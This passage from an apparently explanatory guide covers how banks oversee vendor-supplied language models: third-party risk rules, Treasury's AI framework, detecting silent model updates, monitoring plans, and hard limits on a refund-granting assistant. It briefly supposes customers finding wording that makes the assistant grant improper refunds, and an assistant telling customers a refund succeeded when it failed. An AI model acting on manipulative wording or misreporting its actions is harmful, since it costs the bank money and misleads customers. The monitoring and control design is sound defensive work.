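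Its central principle is that a bank remains as responsible for work it gives to a vendor as for work it does itself. The agencies describe five stages of a vendor relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. They want stricter oversight of "critical activities", which may include those with significant effects on customers. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical, and the imaginary bank could reasonably include the assistant.

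The agencies accept that a vendor may refuse to share information. The bank should then record what it couldn't find out, understand the resulting risk, and consider other evidence, extra controls or a different vendor. An examiner can judge an entry that states the gap and the controls much more easily than a set of unanswered questionnaires. In its shared record of the vendor's model, the bank might write: "The vendor has not disclosed the training data, so the model may have learned other banks' deadlines. It answers from our documents, and software inserts the approved deadline."

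Contracts can cover audits, data use, security breaches and the vendor's duty to keep the service running. The OCC and the other agencies also suggest requiring the vendor to give notice of significant strategic or operational changes. Their examples include mergers, new subcontractors and changes in key staff, but not new versions of a model. The contract should explicitly require notice of new versions, because a vendor could otherwise treat an update as routine. In the earlier Toronto example, the vendor gave 30 days' notice and the review took 45 days, so the bank might ask for 60.

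The agencies warn against performance targets that reward speed or volume regardless of accuracy. For example, if a bank paid a chatbot supplier for every conversation that never reached staff, the supplier would earn more by keeping customers away from staff, even when they needed help with a stolen card.

The agencies also suggest software escrow, which suits language models poorly. In escrow, an independent party holds the vendor's source code and releases it to the bank if the vendor goes bankrupt. A bank can't recreate a language model from source code without the weights, and vendors that keep their weights secret are unlikely to deposit them. Even with the weights, most banks couldn't start running a large model at short notice.

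Small banks have little power to change a large vendor's standard contract. The agencies advise a bank in this position to look for another supplier, do the work itself, negotiate together with other banks, or decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. In practice, the bank must often choose between accepting the contract and limiting what it uses the model for.

### Subcontractors, shared suppliers and exit plans

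A bank may buy its chatbot from a call-centre software company that uses another company's language model, which runs in a third company's data centres. Under the 2023 guidance, the bank considers how much its vendor relies on subcontractors and how well the vendor oversees them. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups asked the agencies to make clear that banks needn't directly manage "Nth-Parties", the suppliers further down such a chain.

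The request is reasonable for most of the chain. A community bank can't inspect a data centre across the country and has no contractual right to. But it needs to know which language model generates the answers, because replacing that model can change the product as much as replacing the vendor. The bank can ask its direct vendor to disclose the model and give notice before switching to another.

Knowing the chain also helps a bank find hidden concentration. If it buys its chatbot from one company and its credit-memo tool from another, both products may still use the same model. The agencies list dependence on a single provider for several activities as a factor to consider.

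A second supplier helps most if it is separate from the first. If two models fail independently and each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, both will be down together for only about 53 minutes a year. If they run in the same data centre and most failures start there, the second contract adds little protection. A bank also can't solve the problem of many banks relying on the same model by itself. If twenty banks use one model and it starts misreading card agreements after an update, customers of all twenty will get wrong answers at once.

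The 2023 guidance also covers plans for moving an activity to another vendor or in-house. This exit plan differs from the fallback in the inventory entry. The bank can use the older chatbot for a weekend, but it needs a permanent replacement if the vendor closes, suffers a serious breach or withdraws the model.

The bank could prepare to switch vendors by testing a second vendor's model once a year with the same questions, documents and error limits it uses for the current one. The new model may need different standing instructions, so it may not work as soon as the bank connects to it. The plan for switching should state how long validation will take, who can order the switch, and how the old vendor will return or delete customers' conversations.

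### The proposed replacement

On 11 September 2026 the three banking agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the 2023 guidance with less detailed guidance. They extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish the new text.

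According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies would drop the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, and would no longer expect a complete inventory of vendors. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Banks could also decide that a young company's other strengths make up for its short history or its inability to share some information.

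The proposal would replace "critical activities" with "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those whose disruption either could cause a non-trivial breach of law or is reasonably likely and could materially harm the bank's finances. This definition fits a payments processor better than the assistant's vendor. If the vendor's model stopped working for a day, the bank would lose little money. If the model kept working but misstated deadlines, customers could lose valid claims, yet it isn't clear that the error would count as a disruption. The bank should therefore base its oversight of the vendor on the risk tier of the use case as well as on the proposed definition.

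Dropping the long lists would save work on low-risk suppliers. But the lists help small banks that have never negotiated a contract for a language model, and such a bank could sensibly keep using the 2023 text as a checklist after the agencies withdraw it.

### Treasury's lexicon and framework

Banks can take some of their definitions of common terms from the AI Lexicon and some of their controls from the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, both of which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026. The framework adapts a general AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

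American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that Treasury developed the tools with a public-private group led by an industry council of more than 70 organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, and a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations. The Cyber Risk Institute co-wrote the framework. Involving people who run bank systems should make the controls more practical, but it also means the industry helped write a standard that others may use to judge it.

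The lexicon draws its definitions from academic work, government sources and existing standards. It is meant to help a bank's lawyers, developers and managers understand each other, and Dortch also expects examiners to use it. But it has no legal force in interpreting regulations or contracts, so it can't settle which systems the April guidance excludes as "generative".

The framework consists of a questionnaire, a matrix of 230 control objectives, a guidebook and a reference guide. The reference guide contains more than 400 pages of examples of evidence, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. A bank first uses the questionnaire to find its stage of AI adoption, which determines how many of the objectives apply. The table takes the stages from Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*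 and the number of objectives for each from FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook*.

| Stage | Use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Few AI features | 21 |
| Minimal | Low-risk uses | 126 |
| Evolving | High-risk uses in operation | 193 |
| Embedded | AI throughout the organisation | 230 |

The objectives include a central inventory of AI, checks on vendors' data practices, defined roles for human oversight and a way to shut systems down. They overlap with the inventory entry above, so the imaginary bank could link each objective to a record it already has.

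The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). This could help banks in negotiations, because a vendor may find it harder to dismiss a request for information about training data if the bank can point to a published control.

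### The cost for a small bank

The stages are supposed to spare small banks unnecessary work, but the first step up adds the most, taking a bank from 21 objectives to 126. If documenting each objective takes three hours, a bank at the initial stage would need 63 hours. Adopting a few low-risk tools would move it to the minimal stage and raise the total to 378 hours, more than nine weeks of one employee's time. Kuehner-Hebert quotes a risk adviser who says community banks are "just getting their feet wet" with tools that summarise emails and draft documents. For such tools, 126 objectives seem excessive, and because the framework is voluntary, a bank can choose the ones that address a real risk.

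Regulators know that small banks have trouble with vendors. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), a request for information, the OCC asked community banks about contract terms, fees and due diligence. In September, regulators proposed guidance on core service providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems, and said these providers sometimes give banks little transparency, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026).

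A small bank can reduce its paperwork more easily than its testing. To support a critical error limit of 0.1%, a bank needs about 3,000 tests without a critical error, which take 100 hours to grade, whether it has 200,000 conversations a month or 2,000. The small bank could accept a limit of 1% and grade 300 tests in ten hours. That would allow only 20 critical errors a month, but each of its customers would face ten times the risk that a large bank's customers do.

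Small banks can share some of this work. If twenty of them buy the same chatbot, each could contribute 150 tests of general behaviour, such as whether it reveals private data or recognises a report of a stolen card. Together they would have 3,000 tests, and each bank would spend five hours grading. The 2023 guidance already allows joint due diligence, provided each bank considers whether the results apply to its own use, and the proposed replacement would encourage it. But the banks have different fees and card agreements, so each still has to test the chatbot's answers about its own.

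A bank that can't afford these tests could restrict the model to choosing from prewritten answers to questions about deadlines and stolen cards. Compliance staff could check the wording of 50 such answers in an afternoon.

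## How is a generative model monitored after launch?

The risk committee approved the card-services assistant after validators tested one version of the vendor's model with one set of instructions, one set of documents and the questions they expected customers to ask. Each of these can change while the assistant is in use.

| What changes | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | A shop's data breach makes hundreds of people ask about unfamiliar payments | Topics shift, or the search more often finds no closely matching passage |
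| Products and documents | The bank raises a fee but leaves the old schedule in the document store | Replies draw on an outdated document, or a test question about the new fee fails |
| The vendor's model | The vendor replaces a version or reconfigures the computers that run it | Answers to fixed test questions change although the bank has changed nothing |
| Standing instructions | A developer asks for shorter replies | Completeness falls on the same test questions |

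The overall error rate can also rise because customers ask about different things, even if the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. Suppose it makes serious errors in 2% of conversations about late fees and 0.33% of all others. If late fees make up 10% of conversations, the overall rate is 0.5%. If a confusing new card statement raises that share to 30%, the overall rate becomes about 0.8%. The bank should therefore track errors by topic, or it may waste days looking for a fault in the model.

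### Changes at the vendor

Vendors often offer both a dated version of a model, which should stay the same, and a general name that points to the current version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that all nine model providers they examined offered versioned names. General names are riskier for a bank because the model behind them can change. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months.

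The imaginary bank uses a version dated 1 September 2026, which prevents most planned changes to the model, but it has to trust the vendor to keep running that version. One person scored nine providers from public material and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in its safety report. The results don't show what vendors tell large customers privately. Six of the providers also had terms that could discourage independent testing, so the bank's contract should say that it may test the model.

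Dated versions of a model eventually expire. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Microsoft automatically upgrades some types of deployment when a version retires. Its retirement schedule listed 1 October 2026 for one version of GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1 as the replacement. A bank that overlooked such a date could be using a newer generation of model that its validators had never tested.

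A model version that hasn't changed can also start giving worse answers because of faults in the vendor's computers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users' first reports looked like normal variation.

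If 0.8% of the assistant's requests went wrong in this way, 1,000 test questions would produce about eight affected replies, and some of those might still be correct. Anthropic's system also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The bank's tests might therefore miss the faulty servers, while a few customers got bad answers throughout their conversations.

Researchers have found cheap ways to detect changes in a vendor's model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared averages over time. Checking a model hourly this way costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for rerunning a set of 100 algebra questions just as often.

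One study tracked 189 connections to models at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. It found none on OpenAI's 19 connections and two on Microsoft Azure's four. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The method also works only if the vendor reveals probabilities, which were available on 23% of the working connections on one large marketplace.

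*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this last problem by finding prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. A small change in the model then noticeably changes how often each word appears. If either method detected a change, the bank would have reason to rerun its own tests to find out whether the change affected answers about fees.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) recounts a 2023 study that found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months. That study compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it provides little evidence on whether a date-stamped version stays the same.

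### The monitoring plan

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, at Wells Fargo, want a monitoring plan to specify how often the bank checks a model, what it measures, which thresholds it uses and what it does when performance is poor. They also want a rule for deciding what to do when measures conflict. They give no results from a live system, and only about half the firms in the 2026 British survey reported ongoing monitoring, so there is little public evidence on how well such plans work at banks.

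The plan below is for the card-services assistant. Its human reviews take about 13 hours a week.

| Check | Coverage | Frequency | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rules | Every reply | Before the customer sees it | Another customer's account number, or a deadline that differs from the approved sentence |
| LLM judge | Every conversation | Daily | An unusual number of flagged replies |
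| Random human review | 200 conversations | Weekly | Four serious errors, or one critical error |
| Targeted human review | 200 conversations about late fees | Weekly | Ten serious errors, or one critical error |
| Fixed test set | 1,000 questions | Weekly and before each change | A new critical error, or a fall beyond normal variation |
| Complaints | All that mention the assistant | Daily | One critical error, or three reports of the same error |
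| Hand-overs to staff | Every conversation, by topic | Daily | A rise or fall of a quarter |

The targeted review covers late fees because the bank has separate controls for deadlines and stolen cards. Reviewers may also find reports of unauthorised payments that the assistant wrongly treated as questions about fees.

The test set needs a fixed part, so that results can be compared from month to month, and new questions, because customers' concerns change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend using production logs in later rounds of validation. If customers start asking about a new payment app, the validators can add some of those questions with the personal details removed.

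A fall in hand-overs may not be an improvement. Suppose the assistant hands over any conversation with a confidence score below 0.95, and the share handed over drops from its normal 10% to 7% after a vendor update. The new model may be producing higher scores without being right more often. The validators should compare the scores with graded answers again before using the old threshold.

For the credit-memo tool, the bank can track the share of drafts that loan officers correct. If the share falls from 8% to 4%, either the drafts have improved or the officers have become less careful. Planting errors in drafts, as in the tests before launch, would help the bank tell which.

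### Why complaints miss errors

Customers can't complain about errors they don't notice, such as a wrong deadline that makes them drop a valid claim. A customer who is given a deadline that is too late may not complain until months afterward, once the claim is lost. Complaints therefore tell the bank more about obvious errors than about costly ones.

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 serious errors a month and one in 50 of the affected customers complains. If errors double, complaints about them rise from 20 to 40. The bank could easily overlook the extra 20 among 600 monthly complaints about cards, especially if customers describe the same fault in different ways.

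Complaints are still useful because they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In Anthropic's 2025 case, users noticed worse answers that the company's own tests had missed. The bank should record whether each complaint involves the assistant and look up the conversation, since a customer may blame "the bank" for something the assistant wrote.

### How soon would the bank notice?

Suppose serious errors double from 0.5% of conversations to the bank's limit of 1%. The assistant has about 46,000 conversations a week, so about 230 more customers would get a seriously wrong answer each week.

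If reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and the error rate is p, the chance of finding at least k errors is one minus the sum of C(n,i)pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k − 1, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations from n. The bank wants this chance to be low at the old error rate, when an alert would be a false alarm, and high at the new error rate.

| Weekly sample | Alert at | Expected errors before and after | False alarms | Weeks in which the bank catches the rise | Reading time |
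|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 6 errors | 2 and 4 | 1.6% | 21% | 13 hours |
| 4,000 at random | 31 errors | 20 and 40 | 1.3% | 94% | 133 hours |
| 200 about late fees | 10 errors | 4 and 14 | 0.7% | 90% | 7 hours |

If the bank read 400 random conversations a week, it would take almost five weeks on average to notice the rise, and it would have a 38% chance of missing it four weeks in a row. Reading 4,000 a week would solve the problem but would require more than three full-time employees.

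The last row applies if the whole rise comes from late fees, with the error rate on that topic going from 2% to 7%. Because the errors are so concentrated, 200 late-fee conversations detect the rise almost as well as 4,000 random ones. But if the bank targets late fees and the rise comes from other topics, the late-fee sample won't show it, and the plan's 200 random conversations would catch it in only about 14% of weeks.

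Targeting also biases the estimate of the overall error rate. Before the rise, the plan's two samples would contain about five errors in 400 conversations, or 1.25%, although the true rate is 0.5%. To correct this, the bank has to weight each topic's error rate by the topic's share of all conversations: 10% × 2% + 90% × 0.33% = 0.5%. Choosing conversations in which the customer objected creates another bias, because it leaves out the errors that customers believed.

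The bank can learn more from small weekly samples by combining them. One method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), dates from 1954 and keeps a running total of errors above an expected level. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying it on vendors' models. With 400 random conversations a week, reviewers could subtract three from each week's number of errors and add the result to the total, resetting it to zero whenever it fell below zero. They would raise an alert when the total reached five. Weeks with four, five and five errors would give totals of one, three and five, triggering an alert even though no single week had six errors.

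This rule takes about five weeks on average to detect the doubling, about as long as the simple weekly rule. But it gives a false alarm only about once in 190 weeks, compared with once in 61.

An LLM judge can read every conversation. Suppose it catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 3% of other replies. It would flag about 1,585 conversations a week before the serious error rate doubled and 1,786 after. Random variation is typically about 40 either way, so the rise would be obvious within a week. But the judge would produce the same rise if its false-alarm rate went from 3% to 3.4%, perhaps because customers had begun asking about something unfamiliar. So people have to read some of the flagged conversations before the bank concludes that the assistant is making more errors.

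*CENTRY* (2026) describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method that combines many automatic grades with a small number of true ones. The method limits the chance of a false alarm even if the bank checks the result every day.

If a bank tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 2% weekly chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about a third of weeks. Staff who investigate that often and find no problem may start ignoring alerts. The bank could require a second signal before restricting the assistant, except for critical errors.

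### Which changes need new validation?

Small edits to a model's instructions can unexpectedly worsen its performance. In April 2026 Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless a task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after introducing it. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

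The fault didn't affect companies that used Anthropic's models through their own software, but a bank could make the same mistake. If it limited the card-services assistant to 40 words per answer, the replies might stay correct but become less complete.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that model providers fully re-evaluate a model after a large change in its abilities, write new documentation after a measurable shift in its behaviour, and disclose a change to a component such as a filter. Their thresholds for these changes are only illustrative. The proposal is about what providers should disclose, so a bank needs stricter rules for its own use. For example, if a new search function might retrieve the wrong card agreement, the bank needs to do more than document the change.

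| Change | What the bank does before customers use it |
|---|---|
| Corrected fee in an existing document | Run the test questions that depend on it |
| New standing instructions | Run the whole fixed test set, with a validator's review |
| New version of the same vendor's model, or a new search function | Partial validation: fixed and new questions, attempts at misuse, hand-overs, and the accuracy of the judge and confidence scores |
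| New language or card | Partial validation of that language or card |
| New vendor's model, new purpose or power to take actions | Full validation |
| Any change that makes critical errors more common | Stop the change, find the cause and validate the whole system again |

Changes that look harmless individually can add up to serious harm. If each of eight monthly edits lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, each drop may be too small to trigger an alert, but the assistant will have lost 2.4 points in total. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest comparing a model's current answers with either those from the previous period or the original baseline. The bank should do both, since only the comparison with the original baseline would show this slow decline.

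The bank can also release changes in stages. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes shadow and canary deployments, in which monitored results determine whether a new version is released more widely. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers real questions, but customers see only the old version's replies. This is safe but doesn't show how customers would respond to the new answers. In a canary deployment, a small group of customers gets the new version. If that group were 5% of customers, it would have about 230 conversations about late fees in a week, enough for one targeted review.

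### Responding to an alert

The bank should decide in advance who responds to an alert. *AI Application Operations* recommends runbooks, which name the person responsible and set out how to assess a fault and switch to an earlier version or a fallback.

Suppose reviewers find 13 serious errors in 200 conversations about late fees. They reread the conversations to check the grades and find that the assistant sometimes quotes a late fee of $30, although the bank raised it to $35 three weeks ago. The old fee schedule is still in the document store. While the developers remove it and rerun the tests, the card-services manager sends all late-fee questions to staff, which takes about eight extra employees a day. The assistant can keep answering other questions.

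If the bank can't isolate a fault, it should switch to the older chatbot and the phone line. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI agents in finance, starting with closer monitoring, then less authority, and finally a controlled shutdown. That order suits an uncertain or limited problem, but if the assistant reveals another customer's payments, the bank should shut it down before investigating.

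Fixing the assistant doesn't help customers who have already relied on a wrong answer. In the three weeks since the fee changed, the assistant had about 13,800 conversations about late fees. If 7% contained a serious error, about 970 customers were misled. The judge would correctly flag about 870 of these conversations and wrongly flag about 390 others. Staff could check all the flagged conversations in 42 hours and refund the $5 difference where appropriate. The judge would miss about 100 misled customers, so the bank should also send the correct fee to everyone who asked about late fees.

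The bank may also have to notify others. Morrison Foerster points out that notification duties in laws, regulations and contracts can apply to AI. A US rule adopted in 2021 gives a bank 36 hours to tell its federal supervisor about a computer-security incident after determining that it is serious enough, for example because it materially disrupted service to many customers. A wrong late fee would not normally qualify. A disclosure of account numbers might separately require the bank to notify its supervisor and customers, so the runbook should tell staff to call the bank's lawyers immediately.

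### When the assistant can act

If the assistant can refund late fees by itself, the bank needs to check each refund before it happens. The OCC writes that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "greater restrictions on autonomy". The bank can enforce these restrictions with ordinary software that the language model cannot change.

Besides limiting each account to one refund a month, this software could check that the account really has a late fee and that nobody has already refunded it. It could also stop all refunds after 200 in one day and send further requests to staff. Suppose customers discover wording that makes the assistant refund any late fee, and it grants ten $30 refunds a minute for eight hours overnight. The daily limit would reduce the bank's loss from $144,000 to $6,000.

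The bank should count the refunds that its software blocks as well as those it allows, so that it can investigate problems before it loses any money. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* recommends watching for agents that repeatedly come close to a limit. If blocked refunds rise from two a day to 50, an attacker may be testing the assistant, or a new version may have misinterpreted its instructions.

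The bank also needs to compare what the assistant told customers with what happened in their accounts. The assistant might write "I've refunded your fee" when the refund failed, or try again after a delay and refund the fee twice. Giving each refund a unique number lets the account system reject duplicates. A daily comparison of conversations and account records would find customers who were told they had been refunded but never received the money.

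Some problems appear only across many actions. The assistant might grant 80% of eligible refund requests in English but only 60% in Spanish, even if every refund it grants satisfies the bank's rules. Reviewers who check refunds one at a time would find nothing wrong and would never see the eligible customers whom the assistant turned away. The bank therefore has to compare refusals as well as refunds.

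To shut down an assistant that can take actions, the bank has to close the chat window, revoke the assistant's access to accounts and cancel any refunds waiting in a queue. Staff then have to check for actions that stopped halfway. For example, if a refund reached the customer's account but not the bank's record of refunded fees, the assistant could pay it again when it restarts.
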